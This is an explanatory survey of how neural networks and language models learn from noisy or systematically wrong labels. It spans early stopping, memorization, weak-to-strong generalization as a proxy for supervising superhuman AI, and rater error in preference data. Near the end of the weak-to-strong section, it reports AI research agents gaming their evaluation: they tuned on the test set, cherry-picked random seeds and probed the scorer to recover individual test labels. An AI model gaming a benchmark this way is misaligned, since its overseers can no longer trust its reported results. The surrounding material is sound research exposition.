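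Networks usually learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels, so stopping training early is a way to learn from noisy labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) show this in an experiment and prove it for a simplified case in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*. They gave half of MNIST random labels and stopped training early. The network gave the true digit for close to 100% of the training images, including the mislabeled ones. When they trained the same kind of network for 200 passes, it fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and did much worse on new images.

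The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer and inputs that fall into tight clusters, each belonging to a single class. The classes are numbers between −1 and 1. If the share of wrong labels in every cluster is at most one eighth of the gap between neighbouring class values, then after a set number of training steps the network gives the true label on every training example, with high probability. With two classes at −1 and 1, the gap is 2, so the theorem allows up to 25% wrong labels in each cluster. With ten evenly spaced classes, the gap is 2/9 and the limit is under 3%. The network in the experiment tolerated far more wrong labels than this, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the effect than for predicting its size. Li and colleagues also prove that fitting the wrong labels requires the parameters to move a long way from their starting values, which takes many more steps.

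The condition applies to each cluster separately, so systematic errors can violate it. If long-upstroke 1s form a cluster and the bank's clerk mislabels 60% of them, the theorem does not apply. Early stopping is also unlikely to help, because a mistake shared by most of the labels in a cluster is itself a simple pattern, and the network will tend to learn it along with the others.

The usual way to decide when to stop training is to watch accuracy on held-out examples. This works even if the held-out labels contain the same kind of random errors, because a better network still agrees with more of them. But if the clerk also labeled the held-out images, measured accuracy would keep rising as the network learned the clerk's misreading.

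Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones in the first stage of training, as did a three-layer network on MNIST. Liu and Lu used full-batch training, in which every update averages over the entire dataset, and attribute the result to the larger effect that each wrong label can have on the network. Arpit and colleagues trained their networks on small batches. It is not settled how much this difference explains the opposite results, but it does mean that how well early stopping works depends on the training method as well as the data.

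### Training to the end

Once a network has fitted every label, including the wrong ones, the question is how much the memorized errors hurt its predictions on new inputs. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows without limit.

| Type of overfitting | Test error with unlimited data |
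|---|---|
| Benign | falls to the lowest achievable level |
| Tempered | settles above that level but below chance |
| Catastrophic | rises to the level of guessing |

The nearest-neighbour rule illustrates the difference between benign and tempered overfitting. It classifies a new image by finding the most similar training image and copying its label. If a random 20% of the labels are wrong, it copies a wrong label about 20% of the time. More data will supply a closer neighbour, but that neighbour's label is just as likely to be wrong. The method is tempered because the error never goes away, but each wrong label affects only the images near it. A rule that takes a vote among many neighbours, and consults more of them as the data grow, is benign because the correct labels outvote the wrong ones.

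Mallinar and colleagues found that networks trained to fit every label behave like the nearest-neighbour rule. They flipped varying shares of the labels in two-class image tasks and trained on increasingly large datasets. The test error settled at roughly the share of flipped labels, and more data did not reduce it. Networks whose training was stopped at the best moment came close to benign, with low error even at sizable noise levels. Priebe and colleagues' proof that some networks approach the best possible accuracy under uniform noise requires a suitable training procedure, and fitting every label was evidently not suitable for the networks Mallinar and colleagues tested.

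The datasets were at most moderate in size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether fully fitted networks might be benign or catastrophic on other tasks. They also observe that practical networks seem to fall between the two extremes that most earlier theory had studied.

A network that memorizes wrong labels also repeats the errors on new inputs of the same kind. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects, then labeled 30% of the cats as objects, which made only 3% of all the labels wrong. A network that fitted all the training labels went on to call roughly 30% of new cats objects, while its performance on other animals was largely unaffected. The labels didn't identify which animals were cats, so the network must have learned to distinguish them by itself.

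Seventy percent of the cats had the correct label, so a learner that chose the most common label for each kind of image would have got every cat right. The network instead gave new cats the same mixture of labels, as if it drew each label at random from those it had seen on cats. Nakkiran and Bansal found similar behaviour in several other learning methods that fit their training data exactly. In such a network, wrong labels can cause errors on new inputs even when correct labels outnumber them.

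### When memorizing is the right thing to do

Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, can slow the fitting of random labels with little harm to performance on real data. But Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that preventing memorization altogether will make a learner less accurate on the kind of data people actually have.

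Feldman counts a label as memorized if the model gives it after training on that example but would be unlikely to give it otherwise. In symbols, for an example i with input x and label y,

memorization of i = P(model predicts y for x, trained with i) − P(model predicts y for x, trained without i).

A value near 1 means the model could not have worked out the label from the other examples. Correctly labeled MNIST digits mostly score near 0, because the model can work out their labels from thousands of similar digits.

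The argument starts from the long tail of rare cases in most collections. A set of bird photographs will have many sparrows and perhaps one picture of a particular owl in flight. If similar owls make up about one in n of all birds, where n is the size of the training set, others will probably appear among new images, and memorizing the single example helps with them. If nothing like it will ever appear again, memorizing it doesn't help but does very little harm. One example isn't enough to distinguish these cases. In a long-tailed collection, the useful rare cases make up a substantial share of all cases, so the best policy is to memorize all the single examples.

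Feldman quantifies this for a collection with 50,000 kinds of example and 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of each kind is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones of their kind in the training set. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the learner's error, where n is the number of training examples. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

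The same reasoning extends to some wrong labels. When an example is the only one of its kind, its label is the best evidence available, and the learner should adopt it if it is more likely to be right than any other label, even though it will sometimes be wrong. When many similar examples exist, the learner can infer the right label from them, so memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and possibly harmful. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), reports that experiments on images and language have since supported the theory, and warns that memorization may do harm when the noise rate is high. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can also combine rare items it has memorized to handle new cases.

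So the errors that a good learner cannot avoid absorbing are those on rare inputs, where it has few similar examples to average over. If a labeling team makes mistakes mostly on unusual cases, which people find hardest to label, a low overall error rate does not mean the learner will avoid absorbing those mistakes.

### Wrong answers inside language models

Language models learn by predicting the next word or part of a word in their training text, so a wrong answer in that text acts as a wrong label. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers looked inside small models to see what happens to the right answer when a model memorizes a wrong one.

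Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 40,000 addition problems with four-digit numbers. 5% of the problems had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. After 4,000 training steps, the model answered nearly all of these problems correctly, although it had only seen wrong answers to them. At about step 5,000 it began giving the memorized wrong answers instead. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of the wrong answers and still solved new problems almost perfectly.

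However, the model still computed the correct answer before overriding it with the memorized one. Du and colleagues read off the first digit of the sum that the model would have given at each of its four layers. At an intermediate layer, this digit was correct on about half of the corrupted sums and matched the memorized wrong answer on about a tenth. One layer later, it was correct on about 0% and matched the wrong answer on about 100%.

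In a second task, the model had to answer questions such as who the crush of Adam's mentor is. Working out the answer requires first identifying the mentor. Memorizing a wrong answer doesn't require that step, yet when the researchers erased the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model also got worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorized. Memorization evidently relied on the model's reasoning. This could help explain why memorizing a few errors barely affects answers to new questions. Du and colleagues kept the noise low, at 2% to 10%, and expect that higher rates would eventually destroy performance on new questions.

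At much higher noise, a network can still contain the rule even when most of its answers are wrong. Liu and Lu corrupted up to 80% of the labels in their modular arithmetic task. In networks that had learned this arithmetic, each neuron's weights form a wave with one dominant frequency. When Liu and Lu kept only that frequency in each neuron, the filtered network gave nearly perfect answers on new sums, even at 80% noise. The part they discarded mainly reproduced the wrong labels, and this memorized noise had masked the rule in the full network's output.

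The frequency filter works because researchers know what the solution to modular addition looks like in the weights. It couldn't be applied to a model's judgement of legal advice, for example, because no one knows what the right solution looks like there. A more general method, which sorts whole neurons into those for the rule and those for the noise, recovered less, apparently because most neurons do some of both.

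Fine-tuning experiments are closer to practice. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a language encoder with about 395 million parameters to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. They used 2,818 training examples. When they replaced 10% of the labels with random wrong options, they detected no loss of accuracy. At 20% the model lost 3.4 percentage points, and at 40% it lost 8.7.

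In Khan and Misri's experiment, a 20% error rate lowered the score by 7.4 points when each wrong label was the option the model already tended to confuse with the right one. The correct label was still four times as common as the wrong one, so a learner with unlimited data would have lost nothing. Rolnick and colleagues had found that bias toward confusable classes made little difference, but they had far more data and spread the errors over several classes except in the most extreme setting. Khan and Misri ran each noise condition only once and drew their test items from the same generator as the training data, so the comparison is more a warning about small datasets than a precise measurement.

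All of these studies use small models or narrow tasks, and the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The studies provide good evidence that a model can memorize a wrong answer without losing the right one, but they do not show how often large models absorb the errors already present in ordinary text.

### The top answer and the sampled answer

Most of the accuracies so far were measured by taking a network's most probable answer. But a language model usually produces text by sampling, which means choosing each piece at random according to the probabilities it assigns. The same network can have very different accuracy under the two methods.

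Suppose that a random 20% of the labels in a two-class task are flipped. On images of one class, 80% of the labels are correct. If the network gives the correct class a probability p, its average cross-entropy loss on these images is

−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest where 0.8/p = 0.2/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8. Training therefore pushes the network to give the wrong answer a probability of 20%, matching how often it appears in the labels. The most probable answer is still right every time, so accuracy is 100% on a test that scores only that answer. But a sampled answer is wrong one time in five, and if a task requires ten right answers in a row, sampling succeeds only about 11% of the time.

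The same calculation applies to the other cases, provided that the network has enough data and matches the shares of the labels.

| Training labels | Probability of the correct answer | Top answer | Sampled answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, 20% flipped at random | 80% | right | 80% |
| Ten digits, 20 noisy labels per clean one | 14.3% | right | 14.3% |
| Ten digits, 100 noisy labels per clean one | 10.9% | right | 10.9% |
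| Long-upstroke 1s, 60% labeled 7 | 40% | wrong | 40% |

By this calculation, the digit classifier that scores over 90% with 100 noisy labels for each clean one would be right only about one time in nine if it sampled its answers. Rolnick and colleagues had no reason to test this, because nobody samples from a digit classifier. But anyone who extends their result to systems that generate text should ask whether the accuracy that carries over is that of the top answer or that of a sampled one.

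Users can move between the two by changing the temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the model samples from its original probabilities. At T = 0.5, an answer with a probability of 80% rises to 94%, and as T approaches 0, the model always gives its top answer. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model trained on an expert who answers correctly, except when sometimes picking at random, will outperform that expert if the temperature is low enough.

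This works only if the experts' errors are uncorrelated, as *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states, because a low temperature amounts to taking a majority vote. For the long-upstroke 1s, where the majority is wrong, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the chance of a correct answer from 40% to 31%, and always choosing the most likely answer reduces it to zero.

Real networks match the label shares only approximately. In every noisy run by Khan and Misri, the model's average confidence was lower than its accuracy on clean test items, the direction the calculation predicts, though their training method also adjusts confidence using some of the noisy labels. A network that has memorized its training set can depart from the shares in a worse way. The classifier that Nakkiran and Bansal trained on mislabeled cats gave the wrong answer as its top answer on about 30% of new cats, so choosing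 the most probable answer no longer avoided the error.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained language models from scratch on text containing 5,000 mathematics problems, each once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, preferred the correct solution to the wrong one in 87.4% of comparisons. But each problem had about twelve possible wrong solutions on average, and when Krestnikov counted all of them, the correct solution held only 59.0% of the total probability.

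A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would have put half the probability on the correct solution. It could still rank the correct solution above a wrong one in nearly every comparison if it spread the other half over several wrong solutions, because each would then have much less than half. Measured against this frequency-copying baseline, the preference for correct solutions was 9 points, and the three smaller models showed none.

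Krestnikov also trained models on text in which the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule. The preference for correct solutions then disappeared at every model size. The largest model gave the correct solution 48.8% of the probability, or 49.3% after correcting for solution length. Models did favor the truth over one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for that. In the other cases, the models predicted solutions that followed the false rule about as well as correct ones.

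## Learning from a weaker teacher whose mistakes can be predicted

Human mistakes usually follow patterns, and so do those of a small language model. If the small model sorts film reviews by looking for cheerful words, it will consistently label sarcastic ones as positive. Training a larger model on a small model's labels is therefore a better test of what happens under human supervision than training it on labels with random noise added.

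Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) ran this test at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They had a small model stand in for a human supervising a future AI system whose work people can't fully check, such as a million lines of code. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student ends up better than its teacher.

### The set-up and the score

The researchers started with pretrained models, which had learned to predict text but had no training on the task at hand. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels to make the teacher, which then labeled a fresh set of examples. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels, to see how well it could have done. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three:

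PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy).

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's labels worked as well as true ones. In a side experiment on photographs, the teacher was right 56.6% of the time. A student built on a strong vision network reached 64.2% with the teacher's labels and 74.9% with true labels, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 0.42. A less capable student reached only 60.7% with the teacher's labels, but its PGR was higher, at 0.58, because it reached only 63.7% with true labels. PGR measures how much of the possible improvement over the teacher a student achieved, so a student can have a high PGR without being very accurate.

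### Results on language, chess and preferences

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. These models are now several generations old, so the trends are more useful than the exact figures.

| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 yes-or-no language tasks | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | an added confidence loss |
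| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | a chain of intermediate models, each teaching the next |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% | extra pretraining on the conversations, without the ratings |

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but the results were worst on preference prediction, the task closest to how developers align models. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

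Their confidence loss rewards the student for trusting itself. It is a weighted sum,

(1 − α) × (loss against the teacher's label) + α × (loss against the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no).

For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a 30% chance and the student predicts "yes". Plain training would pull the student toward 30%. With α at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%. The student first learns from the teacher what the task is, and then trains increasingly on its own predictions.

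This method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, whose own predictions added less. It also relies on knowing that half of the correct answers are "yes", which it uses to set the cut-off for rounding.

### Applying knowledge or copying mistakes

A student trained on the small model's labels for film reviews could learn either to predict whether a review is positive or to predict the label the small model would give it. The two rules agree wherever the teacher is right. The student has probably learned a good deal about the first rule from pretraining, but the second fits the labels better.

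Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training should make the student imitate its teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of 0. More data brings a learner closer to the truth when label noise is random. But when the teacher's mistakes are predictable, the student can beat the teacher only if something keeps it from learning all of them.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, give an example of both outcomes. They wanted GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate while staying accurate, and took their training answers from a weaker model, Falcon-7B. One of these answers, in pirate talk, said that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, when it was Paul Newman. After fine-tuning on such answers, GPT-3.5 met a request for rhymes by repeating the request in pirate talk, although it had easily handled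 the same request before. But when the researchers showed GPT-3.5 several of Falcon-7B's answers as examples, without fine-tuning it, it picked up the accent and still named Newman. They then used these better answers as the training data.

Burns and colleagues measured how often student and teacher agreed, to test whether students copied the teacher's mistakes. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, so the students must have repeated some of its errors. Larger students repeated fewer errors than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to fit them, and the confidence loss reduced copying further. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least when fine-tuning data are limited.

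Accuracy during training gives more direct evidence that the student copies the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping when that accuracy peaked gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than using the teacher's labels to choose when to stop, since a copied mistake counts as correct under those labels.

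In an appendix, Burns and colleagues made the teacher's errors easy to predict. They gave every question an extra sentence stating the teacher's verdict, so the student could imitate the teacher by reading one word. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it.

Another experiment in the appendix held the number of errors fixed and changed only their pattern. The teachers were simple classifiers that used some of the features in a language model's internal state. The student used all of the features, so it could reproduce any teacher exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than its teacher. The researchers then replaced the teachers' labels with true labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the teachers' accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

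Language models are likely to be good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The student models in the main experiments had no comparable training in predicting the small models that supervised them. Burns and colleagues warn that, because of this difference, their results may be better than those from humans supervising a superhuman model.

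### Are 28 of the 34 points imitation?

These results became part of the online argument over whether noisy-label experiments are reassuring about alignment. One commenter tried to work out from the published charts how much copying had cost the student. On a language task, the teacher was right about 60% of the time. The student agreed with it on roughly 90% of the questions it got right and, for a student of middling size, 70% of those it got wrong. Out of 100 questions, that gives

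60 × 10% = 6 errors where the teacher was right, and

40 × 70% = 28 errors where the teacher was wrong.

The student was therefore wrong on 34 questions. The commenter attributed all 28 to the student learning the teacher's mistakes and concluded that imitation was already the main obstacle to better performance.

Another commenter replied that this assumes the student would have answered all 40 of those questions correctly if it had trained on perfect labels. Some questions are hard for both models. Because these tasks have only one wrong answer, a student that misses a question the teacher also missed will agree with the teacher whether or not it copied anything. Two models of the same size would agree on many mistakes even if both had trained on correct labels.

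The estimate doesn't include a result for the same strong model trained on true labels. Burns and colleagues report an average accuracy of 82% for such training on a subset of their language tasks. If that figure applied here, 18 errors would remain with perfect labels, and the teacher's labels would account for a net 16 of the student's 34 errors. That is about half, well below the 82% share that the first commenter's figures imply. The implied PGR is (66 − 60)/(82 − 60), or 27%, which is close to the 25% that Burns and colleagues found for the widest gap between teacher and student, so the figures are at least plausible.

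Even this does not show how many of the 28 errors the student copied, because a teacher's correct labels can also prevent mistakes. If 12 of the 18 unavoidable errors fell on questions the teacher missed, the weak labels would have caused 16 of the 28. If only 7 did, the weak labels would have caused 21, and the teacher's correct labels would have prevented 5 errors elsewhere. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the models question by question.

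In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with newer open models on 15 language tasks. They trained the students with the confidence loss and sorted the test questions by which of the other two models got them right.

| Teacher | Strong model trained on true labels | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 71.9% |
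| right | wrong | 42.2% |
| wrong | wrong | about 10% |

When the teacher was wrong but a model trained on true labels was right, the student gave the wrong answer 28% of the time. Some of that is chance, since retraining on a different half of the true labels also changed about 10% of predictions. When the teacher and the model trained on true labels were both wrong, the student was wrong about 90% of the time. The first commenter's method would count the student's errors in both cases as imitation, although training on true labels would not have prevented most of them.

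So the reply was right that 28 is too high, but copying is a substantial problem even with a method designed to reduce it. Plain fine-tuning, which the disputed estimate was about, would probably lead to more copying.

The 42.2% is surprising in the other direction, because on these questions the student learned something from the teacher that the strong model had not learned from true labels. Training on true labels therefore does not set an upper limit on the student's performance, and a PGR above 1 is possible in principle. Goel and colleagues also found that students gained more on tasks where their initial errors differed from the teacher's, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. They had excluded some teachers that were less accurate than the untrained student, because those teachers sometimes made the student worse.

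### When a student can filter out errors

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) relates the student's improvement to its disagreement with the teacher. The "misfit" is the average squared difference between their predictions. Under certain assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where both errors are average squared distances from the truth.

Suppose three essays contain one, two and three sound arguments and deserve scores of 2, 4 and 6. The teacher gives them 4, 3 and 8, so its scores are off by 2, −1 and 2, an average squared error of 3. The student can only learn scores that are a linear function of the number of arguments, and the line that best fits the teacher's scores gives 3, 5 and 7. These differ from the teacher's scores by 1, 2 and 1 points, so the misfit, which is the average squared difference, is 2. Each of the student's scores is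 one point too high, so its average squared error is 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit.

The teacher's scores were a point too high on average, with erratic errors as well. The student fits a straight line, so it learns the constant error but cannot reproduce the erratic ones. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) concludes that the most accurate teacher may not be the best one, because which errors are passed on depends on what the student can fit.

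The inequality assumes squared error and a student that finds the closest fit to the teacher. The true rule must be among those the student can learn, and these rules must form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. It also relaxes the convexity requirement by blending several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

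This account explains why the student that could reproduce its teacher exactly gained almost nothing. It explains less about large language models, which can presumably reproduce all of a small model's mistakes but copy only some of them. Early stopping, which keeps a network from memorizing random errors, may also keep a student from copying its teacher's mistakes. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) shows that it does so in simplified networks.

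The source of the teacher's errors also matters. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates variance, the error due to chance in the teacher's training sample, from bias, which is systematic. If variance dominates and the teacher is not optimally tuned, a suitable student's error can always fall faster with more data than the teacher's. This is possible only in some settings when bias dominates.

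### Using the student's knowledge to correct the labels

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) returned to predicting chat preferences, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. A team of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days.

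One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example. It first prompts the untrained strong model to compare each pair of answers, using several wordings and both orders of the answers. It then estimates how the teacher's error rates vary with features such as the confidence of each model, and combines the two models' judgments using Bayes' rule.

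Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 30% chance of being better than answer B, and the teacher picks A. On pairs where the teacher picks A 90% of the time when A is better and 10% of the time when B is better, combining the model's estimate with the teacher's choice raises the probability for A to 79%. On pairs where the teacher still picks A 90% of the time when A is better, but also 60% of the time when B is better, the probability rises only to 39%, so the corrected label still favours B. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method then re-estimates the teacher's error rates from the student's predictions.

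Noisy labels alone cannot reveal error rates that vary from input to input, as in the example of the bank and its clerk. The strong model's opinion supplies the missing information if it is informative and does not share the teacher's blind spots. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The base model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers suspect a better way of eliciting them would help.

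The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data. Another worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the strong model's own guesses were worse. The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so were in effect tuning on the test set. Some selected lucky random seeds, and some worked out individual test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

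All these corrections depend on the student and teacher making different mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. If this trend continues, a model that learns from another model's labels will be able to recognize and correct fewer of the errors in them.

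## Errors in human preference data and in the reward models trained on it

When people compare a language model's answers, they take the place of the weak teacher, and a reward model learns from their choices. Some wrong choices are mistakes that could happen on any pair. Others come from habits that most raters share, such as favouring the longer answer, and hiring more raters does not remove these errors.

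### What random flips do to a preference

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability p that a rater prefers the first answer depends on its lead in score over the second. A lead of 1.39 points gives p = 0.8. Suppose raters also click the wrong button with probability h, whatever the pair. The recorded choices then favour the first answer with probability

(1 − h)p + h(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2h)(p − 1/2).

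With p = 0.8 and h = 0.25, this is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The first answer still wins most of the recorded comparisons, as it will for any h below one half. But its margin above 50% falls from 30 percentage points to 15, and a reward model fitted to these choices would score the two answers 0.62 points apart instead of 1.39.

Large leads shrink the most. When h is 0.25, no answer can win more than 75% of its recorded comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 1.10 points. A true lead of 2 points shrinks to 0.80 and a true lead of 5 shrinks to 1.08, so the reward model barely separates a good answer from an excellent one.

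Even with unlimited data, random flips in preference labels can reverse the order of two policies while leaving the order of individual answers intact. This can matter a good deal, because reinforcement learning maximizes the average score. Suppose raters compare every answer with the same plain reference answer. One policy always writes answers 2 points better than the reference. Another writes answers 5 points better half the time and matches the reference otherwise. The second policy is better on average, by 2.5 points to 2. But on the scores fitted to the flipped choices, the second policy averages 0.54 and the first averages 0.80.

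### How often raters disagree

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published estimates of how often preference labels differ from a trusted reference. In a 2023 study of chatbot answers, crowd workers' labels differed 19% to 37% of the time. For reward models and AI judges, the rate ranged from 15% to about 41%, depending on the task.

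More recent estimates vary even more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software that flags labels as suspicious when they conflict with a trained model's predictions.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | language models | 6.1% |
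| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 47.8% |

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates of 25% to 30%, rather than 39%, for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of dialogues from Anthropic, so the method of counting affects the result. A low share in the table also shows only that the labels are easy to predict. If a language model always chose the longer answer, the software would find few contradictions in its labels.

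Disagreement between raters is also an imperfect guide to how often they make mistakes. Two raters who each mislabel 20% of pairs disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of pairs if their mistakes are independent, but on none if they mislabel the same pairs.

Experts do better than crowd workers on some tasks, but others have no answer that experts can agree on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, with experienced researchers choosing the better one in each pair. The researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only labels given with "strong" confidence. Estimated human agreement was still only 77%. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and with 92 pairs, chance alone moves a score by about five points.

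Ordinary annotation involves much less care than this, so its noise rate on comparably difficult judgments is probably higher than a quarter. The 77% figure also doesn't measure how often the favoured proposal would lead to better research, since discussion can spread a mistaken view as well as a correct one.

### Training on flipped comparisons

Gao and colleagues needed to know the right answer to every comparison to measure how noise affects the finished model, so they used a reward model with 11 billion parameters to define the true preferences. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote summaries of Reddit posts and replies in dialogues. The researchers paired its outputs, labeled each pair with the reward model, and corrupted the labels at rates from 5% to 50%.

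They then trained the small model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. DPO scores each answer by how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did, and adjusts the policy so that these scores fit the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry formula.

Up to a noise rate of 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it slightly worse at 50%, where the labels carry no information. This steeper decline at high noise is consistent with the sampling argument for classifiers, in which going from no noise to 10% multiplies the data needed by about 1.6, while going from 40% to 45% multiplies it by four.

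Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of noise: labels flipped uniformly at random, flips that are more likely when the answers are close in quality, and flips caused by adding random amounts to each answer's score. At equal rates, all three did about the same damage, so the researchers conclude that the rate of noise matters, not the type. That conclusion doesn't extend to systematic errors, because in all three cases the chance of a mistake depended only on the answers' true quality.

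The type of noise did matter for cleaning the data. Dropping the pairs with the closest true scores improved results for the second and third kinds of noise, even when it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help with uniform flips, which are as common on clear-cut pairs as on close ones. This filter also used the true scores, which real developers don't have.

Im and Li explain why some preferences can be learned from noisier labels than others. They represent each example as a point in the language model's internal space, where the two kinds of example form two clusters. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the trained model ranks new pairs almost perfectly until the flip rate h is close to 50%, and more data moves that threshold even closer to 50%. If the clusters overlap, the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2h)². The proof assumes that training stops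 after a limited number of steps, as fine-tuning usually does.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on statements that do or don't express a given trait. Accuracy held up well for willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between agents who cannot communicate), where the cluster centres were 18.3 units apart. It declined sooner for desire to remove safety precautions, where the centres were 5.1 units apart. Two traits are too few to suggest that safety-related preferences are generally more fragile, but they show that a flip rate tolerable for one preference may be too high for another in the same model.

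Im and Li add that if the flip rate differs between examples, their theorem should hold with the average rate. This seems safe only when the rate doesn't depend on the examples' content. For example, the bank's clerk mislabeled 10.5% of all images, and the program still learned to misread one kind of digit.

### Losses that correct for flips

If developers know the flip rate, they can build it into the training loss. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for DPO. When the recorded choice favours answer A over answer B, their loss is

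[(1 − h) × (DPO loss if A is better) − h × (DPO loss if B is better)] / (1 − 2h).

This is Natarajan and colleagues' correction for classifiers, in the case where both labels are flipped at the same rate. On average, it gives the same loss as clean labels. For the same guarantee on the policy's quality, it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2h)² times as much data as clean labels, where h is the flip rate. At a 40% flip rate, that is about 25 times as much.

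In their main test, GPT-2 Large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the continuations were. These scores defined the true preferences. The researchers then flipped the labels on 40% of the training comparisons. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO had an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.99 when trained on clean labels. The corrected loss also reached 0.99 despite the flipped labels. Label smoothing, a common remedy that lowers the model's confidence in every label, scored 0.83, which was worse than no correction. When the researchers trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the correction raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94.

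The test was a favourable one, since the researchers had chosen the flip rate themselves and had removed all pairs with nearly equal scores.

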